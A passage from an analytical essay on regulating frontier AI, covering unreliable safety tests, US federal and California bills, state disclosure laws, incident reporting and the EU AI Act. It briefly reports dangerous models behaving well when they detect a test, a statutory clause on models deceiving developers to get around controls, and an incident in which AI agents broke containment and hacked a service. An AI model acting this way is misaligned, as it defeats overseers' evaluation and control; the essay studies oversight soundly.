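Suppose that, in the earlier example, dangerous models behave well in tests so often that the test catches 20% of them instead of 80%. Then 40 dangerous models pass along with 855 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% without any test. The test would still delay 95 safe models, and a pass would no longer bring the risk below the 2% line. Bad results would still be informative, because it is a clear warning when a model misbehaves even though it has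 detected a likely test.

One response is to make tests more like real work and to keep checking after release. The European Union added a test on ordinary roads to its emissions rules after the Volkswagen scandal. A regulator could similarly approve a model for a small group of users, watch what it does and then allow wider use. This is less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. If officials can't trust a passing result, they have to either accept the risk or delay models that no test has shown to be dangerous. Some recent proposals would delay them.

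### Proposals for a federal gate

A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the board access to models for 45 days, but opponents blocked it in September 2026. Companies can plan for a fixed period. Forty-five days is enough to run very many automated tests, but perhaps not enough to investigate a strange result. Experience with drug deadlines suggests that the last week would be the most dangerous. Senate negotiators have since discussed a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

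Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine the company and its models. The company could pay them as long as this did not affect their independence, but the Gujarat experiment gives reason to distrust that arrangement. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

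The court test protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons or to help a competitor, which is a serious concern with any power of this kind. But it puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows less about the model than the company does. If judges required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, they would refuse to block a model with a 40% chance of causing one, even though the calculation above puts the threshold for blocking at 2% or less. "Imminent" is also a poor description of a danger that might develop over several months of use inside a company.

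Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

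The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing better AI systems. The worry is that each model could speed up work on the next until people can't check what is happening. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days. Competition probably explains part of the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90, because a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would make its American rivals wait too. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules that would protect them.

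### Limits on development itself

All the requirements described so far depend, at least in principle, on evidence about a model, but a limit on development applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. It is the most extreme form of conduct rule, because a company can break it by doing ordinary research too fast.

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced bills of both kinds. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would add required risk assessments, state-assigned evaluators and emergency powers to SB 53, the state's disclosure law. It would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain a serious incident. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials could stop a training run in an emergency.

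Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit development directly. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two main restrictions that would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year.

The first restriction caps the share of its computing power that a developer may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would bar a developer from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after last changing it. During that period, the developer could still sell access to the model, test it, train it further and use it for safety and security work. With a 90-day delay, the developer could not use a model finished on 1 June to automate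 frontier research until 30 August, and any further change would restart the 90 days. Customers could use the model straight away, whereas the usual rules keep a model from the public while the company's own staff are already using it.

The bill does not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the delay. From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could also slow development in other ways or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing limits on how fast capabilities advance and even absolute limits on capability. The state would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

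The proposals put the burden of proof in very different places:

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who has to show what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Department of Commerce, through a court |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier development; a much stronger model for the waiting period | The company must assess its risks and admit outside testers | Government, which could block risky training |
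| AB 1 | More than 10²⁵ training operations; stricter duties above $100 million a year in research spending | The company must assess catastrophic risk before internal use and release | Office of Emergency Services, with evaluators inside large developers |
| SB 27 | More than $1 billion a year in research spending and a model above 10²⁵ operations | Nobody has to show a danger for the cap or delay; the state must justify further limits | Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general |

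Critics can fairly object that SB 27 makes the second error by design. Without evidence against any particular model, it would slow research that might lead to new medicines as well as research that might lead to a catastrophe. Supporters reply that evidence may arrive too late to use. "It's just moving too fast," Becker said at the bill's launch. This reply is strongest if tests are unreliable. Someone who expects good tests within a year or two should prefer a gate, since it would not restrict most safe models.

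Another objection is that companies could slow down on their own if they were worried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, replied at the same event that companies know what they are building could be catastrophic but leave basic safety practices undone because none of them will risk falling behind. A common rule would relieve that pressure, but only among the developers it covers. If the delay were longer than their lead over foreign rivals, they could lose that lead without making the world any safer.

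Regulatory capture is a weaker objection to these bills than to most regulation, because their main restrictions apply only to the largest developers. Mowshowitz argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. They would be at a disadvantage to start-ups, but a cap on the share of chips used for research could still favour some large companies over others. If one company uses 400,000 of its million chips for research and a challenger uses 160,000 of its 200,000, a 40% cap would change nothing for the first company but would halve the number of chips the challenger could use for research. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its fractional caps.

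Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of its sponsors, think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for safety research and for federal and international agreements. They also think it may do much less:

- The restrictions exempt models below 10²⁵ operations. Because training methods keep improving, a new model under that line may soon be better than the older and larger ones that the delay holds back. The exemption is the change they most want legislators to make.
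- Independent checks of the companies' figures would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- Each developer could choose how to measure its own computing power.
- The maximum fine could be as low as $1 million per violation per day, depending on a percentage of revenue that the bill leaves blank. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research already spends $2.7 million a day.

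Legislators could fix most of these faults before the bill passes. It is harder to tell how much time any delay would gain. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and rivals don't stop. A cap on all large developers should gain more time, but the estimate suggests that each week of delay may still postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

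California's politics on AI safety have changed quickly. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have both expressed support for new AI safety measures, though that support does not commit either of them to signing SB 27.

Other bills go further. SB 11, also introduced in California on 7 December, would impose a moratorium, and *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent federal ban on artificial superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability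 in nearly every field. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce this ban they would need a test that identifies superintelligence before anyone has built it. In practice, officials would probably have to limit computing power or measured ability instead, which would raise the same measurement problems as the milder bills.

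## Rules that require reporting and disclosure

A legislature can order an AI developer to publish its safety plan without deciding what makes a model safe. That makes disclosure the easiest conduct rule to agree on, and American states have begun with it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

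### How publication can change what a company does

Suppose the developer in the hospital story had to publish how often its model deleted protected files in testing. A hospital choosing between two maintenance tools could buy the one with fewer deletions, a rival could advertise its better score, and investors might worry about lawsuits. A developer that expected this would want to fix the fault before publishing the figures. In *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law firm Thompson Coburn tells business customers to expect transparency reports and audit summaries from AI suppliers, and to use them when choosing what to buy. Akerman, another law firm, likens the Illinois law to securities regulation because the state leaves the public to judge which models are good.

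This kind of pressure depends on readers who understand the information and can respond in ways that matter to the company. A confidential report to a state agency puts little pressure on a company unless the agency can act on it. Officials may still learn from the report which rules to write next, but it protects nobody until someone writes them. Supporters hope that disclosure will ease the evidence dilemma by helping officials learn in this way.

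Economists have studied the US Toxics Release Inventory more closely than almost any other disclosure law. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required American factories to report every year how much of some 300 toxic chemicals they released, but it didn't limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton calculated that the average polluting company lost $4.1 million in market value, relative to the movement of the whole market, on the day the figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their releases by more than their competitors did.

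Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but regulators also tightened clean-air rules in those years, so disclosure can't explain the whole decline. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that as much as 40% of the apparent improvement in Massachusetts could have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' figures with air-monitor readings in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) and found that the readings did not always match the reductions plants had claimed.

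The Inventory's figures were also easier to compare than AI disclosures are. A pound of benzene is the same in every factory, so a newspaper could print a list of the worst local polluters. Developers' safety plans have no common unit, so a shareholder who reads two of them may not be able to tell which company is taking the greater risk.

### California's SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one in AB 1. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous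 calendar year.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A safety plan under the law therefore does not have to mention lost hospital records.

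| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Yearly review; changes and reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a basic report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By release | The public |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside testers' role | Large developers | By release | The public |
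| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |

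The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside testers. The developer chooses what the framework says on each subject, but failing to follow it violates SB 53, which makes the law a management-based rule as well as a disclosure rule. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

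The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If spies stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to file an incident report until the theft caused death or injury. The hospital's lost records would count only if the deletion amounted to loss of control and injured a patient. The duty to report is a conduct rule, but except under the deception clause, it applies only after harm has occurred.

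SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees without these safety duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

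Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the reporting duties. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

### How New York and Illinois differ

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that all three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that all three use the same $500 million threshold for large developers, but only New York expressly exempts universities doing academic research. *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences between New York and California "minor but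 meaningful".

New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an oversight office, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats as New York's main addition to the California model. A permanent office should help more than the shorter deadline, because someone has to know how to respond to the reports.

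Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other American jurisdiction requires. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

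The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. An auditor should notice if a developer promised 10,000 deletion tests and ran 1,000, but will have almost nothing to check if the developer promised only to test "as appropriate".

### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further than any of the three states. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as companies grow, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

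| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a framework, register, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

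The bill would close two of the gaps in SB 53. A new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not comply just by publishing a brief statement of good intentions. According to the summary, developers would also have to report theft of weights and loss of control even if no one had been injured. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

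The verifiers would have a harder job than the Illinois auditors because they would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act is mainly a disclosure law, but it also allows emergency suspensions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the government would bear the burden of justifying the order.

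In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. Its sponsors aim this clause at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause would probably also block the state-assigned evaluators in California's AB 1, but it less clearly covers limits on the pace of research, such as those in SB 27. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties, which would leave them a role if federal enforcement weakened.

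Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Trahan and four other members from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two House committees that day. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The first year of reporting

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not public. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes the portal that developers and members of the public can use to file reports. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Cal OES's first summary for the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only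 anonymous, combined information.

In the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can easily fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, even though a regulator might learn the most from this kind of near miss.

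California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he filed the lawsuit over OpenAI's safeguards, in which he also accuses the company of misleading the public, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the definition had covered the hack, officials would have been entitled to an account of it within 15 days.

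The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about the law.

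In Carnegie's November study of SB 53, Singer and colleagues treat the law as a first step whose value depends on decisions California has yet to make. They ask which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort urgent incidents from minor ones. They want California to obtain enough information about serious incidents, increase the number of people who can evaluate models and prepare for AI that automates AI research. ARI criticizes the law more bluntly, saying that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

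### Who finds AI failures

Evidence from public incidents suggests that such outside sources matter a great deal. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, among other cases, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then ran automated searches for keywords that suggested monitoring, notification or a recall. Companies' own monitoring had caught only 24 of the failures, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and litigants had found the other 456. Among incidents serious enough for the EU's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report.

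A failure that a company finds and quietly fixes seldom reaches a public database, so the 5% figure probably understates internal detection. The keyword search also misses confidential filings, so a developer that properly reported an incident to California would look the same in this data as one that told nobody. The results also don't show that companies broke European law, because many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

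Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest. They suggest that internal monitoring may itself improve compliance, but acknowledge that well-run companies may simply be better at both. This is the study's most striking result, but it is also the weakest, mainly because how a failure was detected was one of the two criteria for deciding whether the company had been monitoring. Incidents caught by internal monitoring would therefore almost automatically score well. The study is better evidence that outsiders find most of the AI failures that become public, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and accept reports from users.

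### How disclosure rules fail

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because it penalizes them for breaking their own promises, and a promise to run a named test before every release is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate testing". The California Assembly's analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Minimum requirements, as in the FRONTIER Act, are the obvious remedy, but officials then have to know what a good plan contains.

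Reporting rules can also penalise candour. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company *C*, and that if it stays silent there is a chance *q* that someone exposes it, bringing bad publicity *P* and a fine *F*. A company that cares only about money will report when

*C* < *q* × (*P* + *F*), which gives *q* > *C*/(*P* + *F*)

With invented figures, let the bad publicity cost $20 million whether the company or someone else reveals the incident, and let a confidential report cost only $100,000 in staff time:

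| Type of report and fine | Cost of reporting | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, $1 million | $20 million | $21 million | 95% |
| Public, $1 million a day for 180 days | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |
| Confidential, $1 million | $0.1 million | $21 million | 0.5% |

This is a strong argument for California's decision to keep incident reports confidential, given how small its fines are. But customers and investors never see the reports, so they can't work as the Toxics Release Inventory did.

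American aviation adopted confidential reporting after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. SB 53 offers developers no such waiver, and a report might later help someone sue them. But copying the aviation rule would be risky, because a waiver is much harder to justify for a company that knowingly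 cut its safety budget than for a pilot who made a slip.

Some disclosures fail because hardly anyone reads them. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Safety frameworks do not need many readers, since a few competent critics can alert everyone else. The confidential summaries are a bigger worry, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to make a company change anything it reads about in them. The office would have only 40 summaries a year to read if ten large developers each filed four.

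A disclosure law may also take the place of stronger rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions on the way to SB 53, after industry lobbying. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Newsom has said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". But the law has not ended the debate in California. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta, who enforces SB 53, joined Senator Becker this month in launching the bill to slow AI development. The danger that disclosure will displace stronger rules is greater in Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding to their own reporting laws.

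Despite these faults, reporting is the conduct rule that does the least harm if it turns out to be a mistake. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If AI proves less dangerous than legislators feared, they can repeal a reporting law having wasted some staff time, whereas a gate or a ban will have kept useful products from people who needed them. Suppose reporting costs ten developers $5 million a year each, or $50 million in total. The last section put the cost of one unnecessary delay at $2 billion, as much as 40 years of that reporting.

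But this comparison covers only the burden of regulating a danger that doesn't exist. If the danger is real, a developer can describe it accurately, file every document on time and still release the model, as long as its own framework allows it.

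## Rules that require safeguards

A safeguard rule goes further than a disclosure rule by requiring the company to reduce the danger, for example by protecting a model's weights from theft. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues note in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that a thief gets the model's abilities for a fraction of the training cost and can bypass the developer's protections. Legislators could require companies to guard against such theft in at least four ways.

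### One safeguard written four ways

| Type of rule | What the company must do | What an inspector checks | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Encrypt stored weights and limit traffic leaving the servers that hold them to 1 megabyte a second | The encryption and the traffic limit | Technology changes and the measure stops working |
| Performance standard | Withstand a three-month break-in attempt by an approved team with $1 million to spend | Whether the team got in | The test can't reproduce the most dangerous attackers |
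| Management-based rule | Work out who might steal the weights and how, write a security plan, follow it and revise it | The plan, and records of what staff did | The documents are good and the security is poor |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent theft | Whether a careful developer would have done more | Nobody knows in advance what is reasonable |

The prescriptive rule's limit on outgoing traffic works because model weights are such large files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second would need 23 days to copy it, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025, and an inspector could check one in an afternoon. But the limit protects less as engineers learn to compress models further. If they can store each weight in half a byte, the theft takes less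 than six days. If they then build an equally good model with a tenth as many weights, it takes 14 hours, even though the company is still obeying the rule. The same limit might also stop the company from selling a video service, which sends out far more data than a chatbot.

A performance standard avoids this problem, because the company has to keep attackers out whatever the size of its model. But realistic attackers are hard to find. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND sorted attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the best intelligence services pursuing a top priority. A hired team can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but it can't blackmail employees or spend years infiltrating the company's suppliers, as an intelligence service might. Such tests are also too expensive to repeat often. If five teams in a row fail to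 get in, the equation for clean tests still allows attackers a success rate as high as 45% per attempt.

Under a management-based rule, the developer might find a danger that no regulator had thought of, such as a contractor's forgotten maintenance account. The main worry is that developers will comply only on paper. If the developer's plan requires a manager to review who has access to the weights every three months, a manager who approves 400 names in ten minutes signs the same form as one who questions each name. A good auditor would ask how many people lost access after the last review.

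The duty of care covers every route to the weights, including ones nobody has discovered, so a company can't defend itself by pointing to a gap in the wording. But the company may not know how much to spend on security. Suppose better security would cost $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. The security is worth buying if a theft would do more than $2 billion of harm, and well-informed people disagree about whether it would. Comparing the company with others is less useful than in most industries, because there are few frontier developers and all of them might be careless.

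### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", from more specific rules, such as a limit of 70 miles an hour. They recommend that legislators start with principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to reduce its risks to an acceptable level, and write more specific rules as people learn what works.

They reason that a specific rule makes sense only if the people writing it understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. With frontier AI, rule-makers often know neither. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, and a regulator can judge a company's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) more easily than it can write detailed rules. A principle also gives a company a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a prescriptive rule makes it use the safeguard the rule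 specifies. Vague duties leave companies unsure what the law requires, but frontier developers are few and rich enough to handle this.

Schuett and colleagues then ask how specific the law should be about each of nine safety practices listed by the British government. Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because officials know what information to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules on testing for dangerous abilities should stay abstract for now, because the science is young and each developer knows best how to bring out its own model's abilities.

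Some threats to AI security are better understood than others. National security experts know a great deal, some of it classified, about keeping secrets from foreign states, but attacks specific to AI are poorly understood. A law could therefore reasonably require a company to encrypt stored model weights while letting it decide how to protect them when the model is running.

The proposal depends on close supervision. Because developers' incentives differ from the public's, Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have investigative powers and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They acknowledge that the same conflict of interest could favor rules, since a company that can't be trusted should not interpret its own duties. The greatest danger is that a legislature enacts the principles, which costs nothing, but never hires the inspectors, leaving companies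 to regulate themselves.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and became more principle-based from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues reply that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry does.

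### Leashes instead of guardrails

Coglianese and Crum also want flexible duties, but they don't expect specific rules to replace them later. A fixed rule works best when the things it governs are alike and go wrong in familiar ways. AI tools differ in purpose, design and training data, and they keep changing. A ban on using race in an AI model, for example, would not stop the model from discriminating by using postcodes as a proxy for race, and it could prevent the developer from detecting the discrimination.

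They would instead rely on management-based rules. How strict this "leash" should be depends on the harm a tool could do and on its record. A tool that has leaked private data might need more frequent monitoring, or a regulator might have to approve the company's plan, which would make the rule close to a licence.

Coglianese and Crum would still allow prescriptive rules for a few well-understood dangers. A law might require a chatbot to give the details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

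An example from Coglianese and Crum shows how this kind of oversight can fail. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not work out what she was. A safety driver was there to take control, but was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. That is plausible, but the company already had a human overseeing the car. Watching a machine that usually works is tedious, so a rule that relies on human oversight should also require evidence that the humans are paying attention.

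### Keeping up with AI

Detailed rules can go out of date within months, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. A principle lasts longer, but the guidance inspectors use to apply it would need revising just as often.

The plan to move from principles to rules also assumes that safety practices will settle down. Practices for encryption and for controlling access to model weights largely have, but methods of controlling AI agents have not, and may never settle if each generation of models fails in new ways. Schuett and colleagues therefore seem right about security, and Coglianese and Crum seem right about the behaviour of general-purpose models, which will probably always require some kind of management duty.

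A company can change its framework the day an engineer finds a fault, far faster than a legislature can amend a law, but something has to prompt the change. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks once a year, and a company might release several models in that time. It would be better to require a review whenever a company trains a much more capable model or gives an existing one access to live systems.

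Legislators can also leave details to whoever can update them fastest. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards. A statute might require adequate security, an agency might list the necessary measures, and a standards body might set the traffic limit. Standards bodies can be slow too, especially when they need consensus, and industry may dominate them.

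### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in California's AB 1. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025.

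The Act doesn't define "adequate". A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety chapter is mainly management-based. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety and security framework and to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its risks to be within that level.

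For the weights, a signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code then lists specific measures, such as encryption, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same aim. The code thus combines a management-based rule with prescriptive measures that companies can replace when they become obsolete. It is weaker on foreign intelligence services, because a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack.

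Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it has done so.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

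These are act-based sanctions, so the Commission can penalise poor security without waiting for a theft. But it must show that the company broke its duty intentionally or negligently, and a company with good lawyers can argue for a long time about what "adequate" means. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though this exemption matters less as newer models replace them.

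### When the state can enforce a duty of care before harm

Under ordinary negligence law, carelessness has no legal consequences until it harms somebody. A statute can change this, but it has to give someone the power to enforce the duty of care, because there is no victim to bring a claim. It also has to provide a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone having suffered a loss, such as a fine or an order to fix the problem.

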